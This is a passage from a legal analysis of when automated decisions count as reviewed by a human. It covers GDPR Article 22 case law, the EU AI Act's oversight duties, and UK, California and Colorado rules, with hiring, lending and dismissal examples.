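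Authority to deviate from an automated result can also mean little if the rules favour that result. In the Netherlands, a computer-scored questionnaire takes the place of a psychologist's or psychiatrist's opinion on applicants for gun licences. The District Court of The Hague held that the licensing decision was not solely automated, because the police chief weighs the score together with a background check and the applicant's own statements, and a bad score does not inevitably lead to refusal. But the police refuse an applicant with a bad score unless something clearly casts doubt on it. An applicant with a bad score and an unremarkable file is therefore refused because of the questionnaire, even if an officer has read the whole file carefully.

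### Courts outside data protection law

In the Buona Scuola litigation, Italian teachers challenged the algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign them to schools. According to Mike, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held in 2019 that such an algorithm was subject to the same legal oversight as any other administrative act. The ministry could automate a large number of standard decisions, but it had to disclose that it was doing so, identify the algorithm, and provide adequate opportunities for human intervention and redress.

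Disclosing the algorithm is especially useful with a rule-based system like this one, because a teacher can apply the rule to her own case and a judge can check both the rule and the result. It is less useful for finding out whether an official has really reviewed a case, because it doesn't show what the official did.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing if written warnings about its limits accompanied it. The score could not determine the sentence, and judges had to explain which other factors supported the sentence. Judges would nearly always pass a test of real review based only on authority and competence. The warnings give judges a reason to be careful but do not show whether they were. The required explanation is better evidence, though a judge can find good reasons for a sentence without knowing how much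 the score influenced it.

### Several automated steps

A genuine review at the end of a process may come too late. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and its software selects 40. A manager then spends half an hour on each one and often departs from the software's ranking. Her review is real, but she never sees the other 960 applications.

Early enforcement tended to miss decisions that were effectively made before the last stage of a process. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that in every case they studied, the court or authority assessed the last stage to decide whether the process was solely automated. In SCHUFA, the court looked at an earlier stage and treated the score itself as a possible decision. Mike argues that courts should go further and judge several automated steps together if their combined effect on a person is significant, even if each step seems minor. Otherwise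 a controller could divide a decision into small parts and put its only reviewer where little remains to decide.

This is partly a proposal, and many of the decisions he cites concern the seriousness of the effect rather than the quality of the review. It is also hard to apply in practice. In the hiring example, one person reviewed the 40 files and no one reviewed the 960, so calling the whole process human or automated would be wrong for one of the groups. A court would do better to ask, for each applicant, whether a reviewer received the file and could still change the result.

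### Proof of review and who must produce it

Employees usually say that they use their own judgement, and many believe it. A court that wants more than their word could ask for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and training material | Whether reviewers may disagree and know how to read the output | Whether they follow the instructions |
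| System logs | Which documents a reviewer opened before deciding | Whether he or she thought about them |
| Time per case | Whether there was enough time to read the file | How the reviewer used it |
| Override rate | How often reviewers depart from the output | Whether they were right to agree or disagree |
| Written reasons | Which facts the reviewer cites | Whether those facts led to the decision |
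| A sample decided without the output | How much the output changes decisions | Whether reviewers behave the same under normal pressure |

Some of this evidence can disprove review more easily than prove it. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the log shows that a clerk closed it after 40 seconds, the clerk did not read it. But a clerk who had the file open for twelve minutes may have read it or may have been doing something else. A clerk's reasons are more convincing if they mention specific information that the system did not have, such as an applicant's payslips, than if the same sentence appears in 300 files.

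A written policy is weak evidence of real review for similar reasons. The controller writes it before the cases arise, usually with the law in mind, and can promise careful review while setting targets that make it impossible. Even a sincere policy may have little effect on a tired adviser. The lack of a policy is stronger evidence that review is nominal, as the Portuguese case shows, because reviewers without criteria can hardly disagree with a score consistently. So courts can reasonably require guidance without accepting it as sufficient proof of real review.

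The controller holds nearly all of this evidence, so it would be unfair to expect an applicant to produce it. The CJEU said in SCHUFA that controllers must be able to demonstrate compliance, which supports placing the burden of proof on them. Mike cites a stricter version by the legal scholar Sarra, under which a decision counts as solely automated unless the controller shows that a person specifically and materially intervened in that decision. General monitoring would not be enough. Sarra also requires that the intervention be one that would have changed the outcome. Read literally, this would make a decision solely automated whenever a careful reviewer agreed with the system, so it is more sensible to ask whether the review could have changed the outcome.

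The 2025 AMAS ruling apparently required less evidence than Sarra would, since the court relied on general arrangements and the absence of signs to the contrary. The case also shows why it helps for a regulator to be able to act without a complaint. The Austrian authority opened its investigation on its own initiative, whereas a jobseeker would have known only about her own interview.

### What reviewers could do and what they did

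Most of these decisions concentrate on what reviewers could do. In at least some cases, this is because a regulator that has to decide before a system starts can only examine the plan. The Portuguese university had not yet used its software, and the AMS had not yet made AMAS compulsory when the authority banned it. Controllers also need to know in advance whether a system is lawful, and they couldn't know this if lawfulness depended entirely on how attentive each employee later was.

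A test of the reviewer's authority and competence can give a different result from a test of the reviewer's conduct. Suppose two AMS advisers have the same training and the same right to correct scores. One asks jobseekers about debts and housing and changes 12 of 100 scores, while the other asks a few polite questions and confirms all 100. Under a test of authority and competence, neither adviser's decisions are solely automated. A court that looked at conduct would suspect the second adviser's cases, but all 100 scores may have been right, so it would have to check the files for facts that should have made the adviser hesitate.

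The Verwaltungsgerichtshof came closer to testing what advisers actually do when it asked how much weight other factors had in practice. But its test still concerns the role of AMAS in general, and it is unclear how it applies to a jobseeker whose adviser ignored a sound procedure. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court would have treated her case as misuse of a lawful system, for which the AMS might be responsible under other provisions of the GDPR. She could therefore lose the safeguards of Article 22 because her adviser could override AMAS, even if he never did, and the other provisions would not help her much if she wanted someone to reconsider her case.

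## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR does little for a jobseeker whose adviser can correct scores but never does. The EU AI Act regulates the scoring system and the organisation that uses it before anyone decides her case. The Act's Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint those people. Both duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and welfare. There is no enforcement record yet, so the only sources for interpreting these duties are the Act's text and draft guidance.

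### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the basic duty in the first of its five paragraphs. Providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A vendor whose ranking tool hides rejected applicants' files would probably have a problem under paragraph 1, even if its customers employed excellent recruiters.

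Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore supposed to catch the errors that better data and testing did not remove, which are likely to be the less obvious ones. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a vendor's manual tells recruiters to read the rejected applications, but most recruiters predictably don't, the vendor arguably has to design for those recruiters too.

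Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a hiring tool could block any rejection until a recruiter has opened the CV, or its provider could tell the employer to have a second recruiter read a sample of rejections. The employer could neglect that instruction more easily than it could bypass the built-in block.

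Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a recruiter with a ranking tool, the five abilities could mean the following:

| Ability in paragraph 4 | Example for a recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the tool often misreads career breaks |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a low rank makes a good CV look worse |
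| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 70 is a probability or a position among the applicants |
| Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Inviting the applicant in 700th place to an interview |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halting automatic rejections after a faulty update |

These abilities cover competence and formal power fairly well. They cover information less well, since a recruiter may understand a score but lack the documents needed to check it, and none of them concerns time. Paragraph 4 also covers only what overseers are able to do, so a vendor is not in breach merely because a recruiter who could override the tool accepts 1,000 rankings in a row.

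### Two people for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The value of the second check depends on the two checkers working "separately". Suppose each wrongly accepts 20 out of 100 false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only about four of the same matches. If the same resemblance fools both, or the second checker copies the first, all 20 may get through.

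EU or national law may set aside the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A weaker rule still applies when police use systems that identify people afterwards, for instance from recorded footage. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the deployer's duties, which bar police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of such a system. The word "solely" raises the same question here as in Article 22.

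### The provider's duty and the deployer's duty

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not define "support", but it could reasonably include enough time. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Those logs could later show which files an overseer opened, if the provider built the system to record this.

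*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) shows how these duties apply to hiring. Punzi and colleagues worked with staff at a bank to develop a compliance checklist for a tool that extracts information from CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist. Human resources staff make the final decision. The tool relies on another company's general-purpose AI model. The tool's vendor must meet the high-risk requirements but may not get enough technical information about the model to do so. Punzi and colleagues warn that the employer may then struggle to oversee the tool meaningfully.

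In a hypothetical case, an employer uses such a tool to rank 1,000 applicants. The tool misreads a career break and puts a strong candidate in 700th place. The recruiter's screen shows the top 40 and an override button, and she has to open a menu to see the other 960. In the manual, the vendor warns that unusual CVs may score too low and tells employers to have a trained person check the rejections. The employer has sent the recruiter on a course and given her an afternoon to finish the shortlist.

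Both companies can cite steps they took. The vendor supplied a warning, an instruction and an override button. The employer, which could not redesign the screen, appointed a trained recruiter with authority to use that button. But checking 960 CVs at three minutes each takes 48 hours, and neither company made sure that the recruiter had that much time. The vendor does not control the employer's staffing, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. If the model's owner keeps its workings secret, both companies may be unable to explain why the tool misread the CV.

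An authority could still find against both the vendor and the employer. It could decide that nobody can effectively oversee a tool that hides 960 applicants from the recruiter, and that one afternoon of training does not provide the necessary support. Both companies would escape responsibility only if the authority checked the vendor's manual and the employer's training records separately, without asking whether the recruiter could do the job they describe.

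Some deployers seem unaware that they have duties of their own. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act, describes "That is the vendor's job" as a misconception about Article 26. This is one adviser's experience, not a survey, but it fits the hiring example.

An employer can also take on the vendor's duties. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on a provider's obligations. For example, if an employer starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants, and the chatbot's maker has excluded such uses, the employer could have to meet the requirements of Article 14 itself.

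### Systems that escape high-risk status

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses in eight areas, including employment and essential services. However, a listed use does not always make a system high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, paragraph 3, a system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that the system is intended for at least one of these tasks:

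- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment in one of the listed uses.

The provider makes this assessment itself and has to document it before putting the system on the market. It could therefore avoid the duty to ensure human control by claiming that a human is already in control. For example, it could argue that its tool only prepares a decision that a recruiter will make. If the argument succeeds, the provider no longer has to design the tool for effective oversight, and the employer no longer has to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26.

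The European Commission's draft guidelines leave much less room for this argument. They state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls within a listed use, because that depends on the system's intended purpose. A provider may cite human involvement to show that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work, but cannot exempt the system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This is stricter than the paraphrase in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, which makes the classification depend on whether the person can overturn the output. Under the draft, a recruiter's full power to overturn a ranking does not take the ranking tool out of the high-risk class.

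The draft also interprets the exempt tasks narrowly. Software may sort visa documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not label documents as more or less useful. It may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but a recommendation on the individual case no longer counts as preparatory. A provider cannot qualify for the exemption by dividing a system into modules that each look harmless, because the draft assesses them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Mike wanted courts to assess automated steps together in a similar way under Article 22.

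The exemption never applies to a system that performs profiling, the GDPR's term for the automated evaluation of a person. Credit scores and rankings of job applicants generally involve profiling, so the exemption is not available for the most obvious candidates for the circular argument.

The same exception can apply to software that checks human decision-makers. In one of the draft's examples, a tool looks for departures from past recruitment decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might qualify as pattern detection, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A tool that compares past benefit decisions without evaluating individual officials can qualify for the exemption. An employer that wants software to identify which recruiters rubber-stamp decisions may have to arrange human oversight of that software too.

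The exemption is still a concern for tools that evaluate nobody but determine what the decision-maker sees. Suppose a program condenses a 30-page benefit application into one page and omits a doctor's letter explaining a missed appointment. It gives no score or recommendation, yet the official will probably never consider the letter. The draft's visa example suggests that tools that filter out or hide documents should not be exempt, but the provider makes the first assessment and has a reason to call the summary preparatory. Even the final guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

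### "Effectively overseen" and "solely automated"

Article 22 stops applying once a human is sufficiently involved, but the AI Act's duty does not depend on whether a human takes part. The National Law Review notes that AI-supported decisions on hiring or discipline may fall within the high-risk rules even if a person formally makes the final decision. A bank may therefore avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign its decisions, but this does not exempt it from the AI Act.

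In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 22 seems to call for a gate and Article 14 for a switch. They argue that the test under Article 22, as worded, is whether a human was present in the decision chain, while the test under Article 14 is whether a human was effective as an overseer. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

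An arrangement can therefore satisfy one article and fail the other, as these three invented banks show.

| Arrangement | Article 22 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses loans immediately, while a trained supervisor monitors it and can reverse any refusal | Most refusals are solely automated, so the bank needs an exemption | Oversight may well be effective |
| A clerk must confirm each refusal but cannot interpret the score | The bank will claim human involvement, which a court may reject as nominal | Oversight is probably ineffective |
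| A loan officer reads each file, understands the score and can depart from it | The officer's decision is not solely automated | Oversight may well be effective |

The articles also differ in what the refused applicant can do. Article 22 lets her demand human intervention if the bank relies on contract or consent to automate the decision. Article 14 regulates a product and gives her no right to have anyone read her file. Article 26 does require the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make the decision.

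Baum and Laux distinguish between monitoring a system in real time, reviewing its results periodically and setting limits in advance. Only someone who can intervene before an output takes effect can change that decision. A manager who examines 50 of last week's 1,000 loan refusals and then adjusts the software may help future applicants, but not those refused last week. Article 14 calls for the ability to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", so periodic review alone looks insufficient for loans, although the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves some room to argue otherwise.

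Article 14 and Article 22 of the GDPR differ more in wording than in practice, because courts and regulators already look for real review under Article 22. Article 14 also doesn't always separate overseers from decision-makers. Its reference to automation bias specifically mentions systems that make recommendations to people who decide, and its biometric rule requires two people to take part in the process.

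When one person has to be both gate and switch, Baum and Laux suggest having an independent colleague review overall patterns and designing the system to show where the decision-maker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Long use of a system can also change how its overseer thinks. In their example, a clinician who works with an early-warning system in intensive care gradually learns to see danger in the system's terms, even when overriding it, and so becomes less able to notice what it regularly misses.

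### Whether awareness of bias is enough

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a person can know about a bias and still be subject to it. A recruiter may remember the warning from her training and still find the applicant ranked 700th unconvincing, because the rank has influenced how she reads the CV. Experiments are needed to find out whether training and warnings make reviewers more critical.

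*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* supports this criticism with a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed a knee ligament injury from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper presents this as a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. The figure suggests that professional expertise is not enough protection, but it doesn't show that awareness is useless, because the paper does not report whether anyone had warned the clinicians about the bias. Because the figure is a share of errors, not of diagnoses, it also doesn't show whether the clinicians did better or worse with AI overall.

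*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader claim that there is no evidence human oversight works. If that were true, better training would not make Article 14 effective. A rule could address the narrower criticism by requiring evidence that overseers catch errors, whatever they know about their own biases.

Technical standards and official guidance could provide such a rule. For example, a standard could require a vendor to test its hiring tool on 200 applications, 20 of them with deliberately wrong rankings. If the overseers correct 14 of the 20 and wrongly change nine of the other 180, they have caught 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly changed 5 per cent of the correct rankings. The standard could set a minimum for the first figure and a maximum for the second.

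This would be much better than a training certificate, but the result would hold only for the conditions of the test. A recruiter who had five minutes per application in the vendor's test might have 30 seconds at work. The vendor would have to state how much time its overseers had, and the employer would have to give its own overseers the same. Baum and Laux add that any threshold is hard to set when nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough" and the effect of oversight depends on the technology, the person and the workplace together.

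A weak standard could also do harm. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated on 21 October 2026), a high-risk system that conforms to harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. If the oversight standard required only a manual, a warning and an override button, the vendor in the hiring example could claim that presumption even though the recruiter had no time to check the rejections.

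### Missing standards and later deadlines

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects that standards are being prepared for.

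CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to develop standards faster. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry before it, which is open to national members and stakeholders, has a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If a draft on oversight contains no measurable test, the first published version may therefore still lack one, even if critics point this out during the enquiry.

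Official guidance is also incomplete. Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on high-risk classification, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will help providers decide whether Article 14 applies to them, but not how to comply with it. The Commission has announced separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on how responsibilities are divided along the supply chain. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

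The high-risk duties do not apply yet, partly because the standards are late. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation separate from the proposal to amend Article 22, postponed them to December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Providers may therefore have to comply with Article 14 before anyone has agreed on how to measure effective oversight.

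Many existing systems will stay outside the duties even after the rules start to apply. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's draft sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Private employers have no such deadline, so a company that buys a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep using it for years without having to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26.

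## British and American laws that define the reviewer's task

Since February 2026, the test in British data protection law has been whether the human involvement in a decision was "meaningful". California and Colorado specify in more detail what a reviewer must know, read or be free to change. Most of their provisions start on 1 January 2027, almost a year before the EU AI Act's duties for hiring, credit and welfare systems.

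A hypothetical dismissal makes these laws easier to compare. Over four weeks, a warehouse worker spends 160 hours on shift, and her scanner records 14,400 items. Her employer's software calculates a productivity score of 90 items an hour and recommends dismissal because the target is 95. Her manager reads the recommendation and approves it two minutes later. He doesn't know that her scanner failed for two eight-hour shifts, which is recorded in a maintenance log he never opens. She kept picking items during those shifts, but nobody counted them. In the other 144 hours, she picked 100 items an hour.

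### United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Regulators had already interpreted the old article in much the same way. The Act does not define "meaningful". Its only guidance is that anyone judging the involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling.

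The worker's dismissal ends her contract, so it has a legal effect. Her score is a form of profiling because it evaluates her performance at work. The manager looked only at that score, so a court would probably find that his involvement was not meaningful. But the Act does not specify how much profiling is too much, and it does not mention time. The employer could still argue that the manager understood the score and was free to reject it.

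Even if the employer lost that argument, the dismissal would not be unlawful for that reason alone. The EU's Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exemption applies, whereas the British version generally permits them if the controller provides safeguards. The controller must inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act keeps a prohibition mainly for sensitive data. If the score used health data to account for sick leave, for example, the employer would need either the worker's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal ground and a substantial public interest.

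The duty to inform the worker applies only if the decision was solely automated. An employer that regards the manager's click as meaningful will think it has nothing to tell her, so she may never learn that she could have asked for a second review.

That second review could also be nominal. Article 22C requires "human intervention" but does not explicitly require it to be meaningful, so another manager might spend two more minutes on the same score. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but the Act then explicitly requires them to reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

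Ministers can change much of this by regulation, with Parliament's approval. Article 22D lets them declare that human involvement in certain cases is or is not meaningful, and that particular measures are not adequate safeguards. They could use this power to require a reviewer to consult evidence other than the score, or to accept a quick approval like the manager's.

The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The manager would pass this test easily, and so would a colleague who approved every dismissal without reading it.

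Official guidance may make the general test more precise. According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the Information Commissioner's Office intended to publish updated guidance on automated decisions in spring 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on local government by a London innovation body and the law firm Shoosmiths, recommends that reviews be prompt, competent and more than a formality. A council could not determine from these criteria alone whether a two-minute review is enough.

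### California: corroboration by a person

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which takes effect on 1 July 2027, regulates discipline and dismissal by most public and private employers but excludes gig workers. According to the National Law Review, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on its output, a person must corroborate the decision. That person may check the decision against the data behind the output or other relevant material, such as the employee's personnel file or past evaluations. The employer must then tell the employee that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the decision. The employee may ask for a description of the data behind it.

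The warehouse manager only read the recommendation, so the employer would struggle to show that he corroborated anything. If he had instead spent his two minutes checking that 14,400 items divided by 160 hours is 90 items an hour, he could say that he had corroborated the decision with the same data.

Such a check would reveal a mistake in the calculation or another worker's figures under her name. But it is not independent, because the scanner missed about 1,600 items and the manager would make the same error as the software. The two-person rule for biometric identification has a similar limit, since both checkers may mistake the same resemblance for a match.

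How much the manager learns from the same data also depends on the level of detail. Unlike the total, a list of individual shifts would show 18 shifts with about 800 items each and two with none. A careful manager would wonder why a worker who otherwise beat the target had twice picked nothing for eight hours. To find out, he would need other information, such as the maintenance log or the worker's own account. Since the law apparently accepts either kind of information, an employer can choose the check that is less likely to reveal the mistake.

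Another article in the National Law Review reports that employers may not use a system at all if a human reviewer cannot independently verify or corroborate its output. This could be a serious obstacle for a vendor whose score combines hundreds of factors in a secret formula. The warehouse software would not have this problem because anyone can repeat its division, though repeating the calculation does not show that it measured the right thing.

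The employer's duties also depend largely on how it describes its own reasoning. If it says the score was only one of several equal factors, it did not rely on the system "primarily" and does not have to corroborate the decision or notify the employee.

California's privacy regulator has adopted a more demanding definition. Its regulations, in force from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out what counts as involvement. The reviewer must:

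- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second condition uses "and" where SB 947 uses "or". A manager who only repeated the division would arguably meet SB 947's duty to corroborate, but his review would not count as human involvement under the privacy regulations, because he ignored the maintenance log. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq likewise concludes that businesses cannot avoid the regulations by adding nominal review.

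If human involvement is missing, the business must give notice before it uses the technology. It must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include some hiring and admission tools that work as intended without unlawful discrimination. The regulations cover only businesses that exceed one of three thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or personal information from 100,000 consumers or households. A small warehouse company could therefore fall outside the regulations but still have to comply with SB 947.

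California passed SB 1120 in response to health insurers' use of algorithms to refuse care. Since January 2025, software may help process treatment requests, but only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Because SB 1120 specifies both the reviewer's qualifications and the information to consider, it leaves less room for the minimal check that SB 947 seems to allow, though it cannot guarantee that a physician with hundreds of requests reads each file.

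### Colorado: a presumption that the score mattered

Colorado's law on automated decisions can apply even if a person carefully reviewed the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and education. It applies when an automated output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) therefore warns employers that there is no general exception for decisions that a human reviews.

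The Act does not say who must prove that a score influenced a decision, so the state's Attorney General took up the question in the rules. The technology industry association CCIA asked for a presumption in favour of employers. CCIA (2026) also argued that general-purpose AI tools should fall outside the Act if a human retains full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the tool's output. This would have exempted such tools based on the reviewer's formal authority, regardless of how the reviewer used that authority.

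The Attorney General chose the opposite presumption. The first draft, in August, offered two possible standards. Both contained a rebuttable presumption of influence, according to Byte Back (2026), a blog on data privacy law. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) reports that the presumption applied if the outcome was consistent with the output and either the decision-maker had seen the output or the output had determined which data the decision-maker saw.

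The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision. A rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process. To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the decision-maker:

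- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise for such a review.

In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. An employer cannot rebut it if the manager just hires the first name on a ranked list.

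The warehouse employer would fail for the same reason. The manager consulted no substantial information besides the score, and the two minutes in the system log suggest he did not have time to. The Act would therefore apply to the dismissal.

Staney also lists, as possible evidence, a decision by the employer that was inconsistent with the output. This is reasonable, since a company that never departs from a score will find it hard to prove that its decisions are independent. But an employer could easily produce such evidence by overriding a few recommendations in unimportant cases. The evidence would be more convincing if the employer could also show why it departed from the output.

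*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the Attorney General to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The Act does require that an output affect the outcome, not merely that a manager see it. But it also expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions, and employers rarely pay for scores that they intend to ignore. A careful employer can also avoid the presumption by having managers reach and record their decisions before they see the score, which would be good practice anyway, provided that the software has not already narrowed down the files.

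If the employer's rebuttal succeeds because the hiring manager really did review everything, the Act no longer applies, and a rejected candidate loses the right to an explanation and a second review. Careful human review therefore releases an employer from its duties in Colorado, as it does under Article 22, but in Colorado the employer must first produce evidence of the review.

Once the Act applies, the worker has a right to "meaningful human review" on request. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, training for the task, and enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and principal factors. The Act also requires that the reviewer "considers relevant, available primary evidence" and "does not default to the system output". In the warehouse worker's case, that evidence should include the maintenance log. The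 reviewer may still confirm the dismissal for good reasons.

Of the four definitions, this one comes closest to describing real review, but it applies only after the decision. Colorado does not require the manager to have looked at anything before he dismissed the worker. The employer has 30 days to send a disclosure that explains the role of the score. According to Staney, the employer must then confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without any help from AI. Even if the worker asks on the day the disclosure arrives, she could wait 75 days for an answer.

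The Act also limits the right to what is "commercially reasonable", and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request. Some people have no right to review under the Act. It does not cover decisions about independent contractors, according to the law firm Littler. The Act lists public benefits among its fields, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's office has said the Act does not apply to state and local governments.

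### Proof and remedies compared

| Law | Trigger | What the reviewer must do | Who must prove it | Main remedy | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Contribute meaningfully, which the Act does not define | The controller must be able to demonstrate compliance, but there is no presumption | Human intervention, a complaint or a claim for compensation | 5 February 2026 |
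| California, SB 947 | Sole or primary reliance on a system for discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the decision with the same data or other information | Probably whoever alleges a violation | Civil penalties and injunctions, but no lost wages | 1 July 2027 |
| California, privacy regulations | A significant decision without human involvement | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and be able to change the decision | No presumption of influence | An opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
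| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | On request, consider primary evidence without defaulting to the output | The employer must rebut the presumption of influence | An explanation and human review, which only the Attorney General can enforce | 1 January 2027 |

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the warehouse keeps no record of how long the manager took or which documents he opened. In California, a worker who alleges sole reliance on the score would have little to contradict the manager's claim that he considered her whole file. In Colorado, the employer would have no evidence to rebut the presumption. Employers there must also keep, for three years after a decision, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance.

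However, Colorado's presumption determines only whether the Act applies. If a second manager later confirms the dismissal, the rules Staney describes do not presume that this manager defaulted to the score. The Attorney General would have to prove it, and, like European authorities, would find it difficult to prove what a reviewer thought.

SB 947 is the only one of these laws under which the manager's two-minute approval could itself make the dismissal a violation, but its remedies offer the worker little. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are the main enforcers. Employees can sue for penalties on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act, but the penalty is $500 per violation, according to the National Law Review. For someone earning $22 an hour, that is less than three days' pay. Courts may also award punitive damages, injunctions and legal fees, but not lost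 wages or damages for emotional distress. A federal bill would let workers claim their actual losses or up to $20,000 per violation, but it is unlikely to advance.

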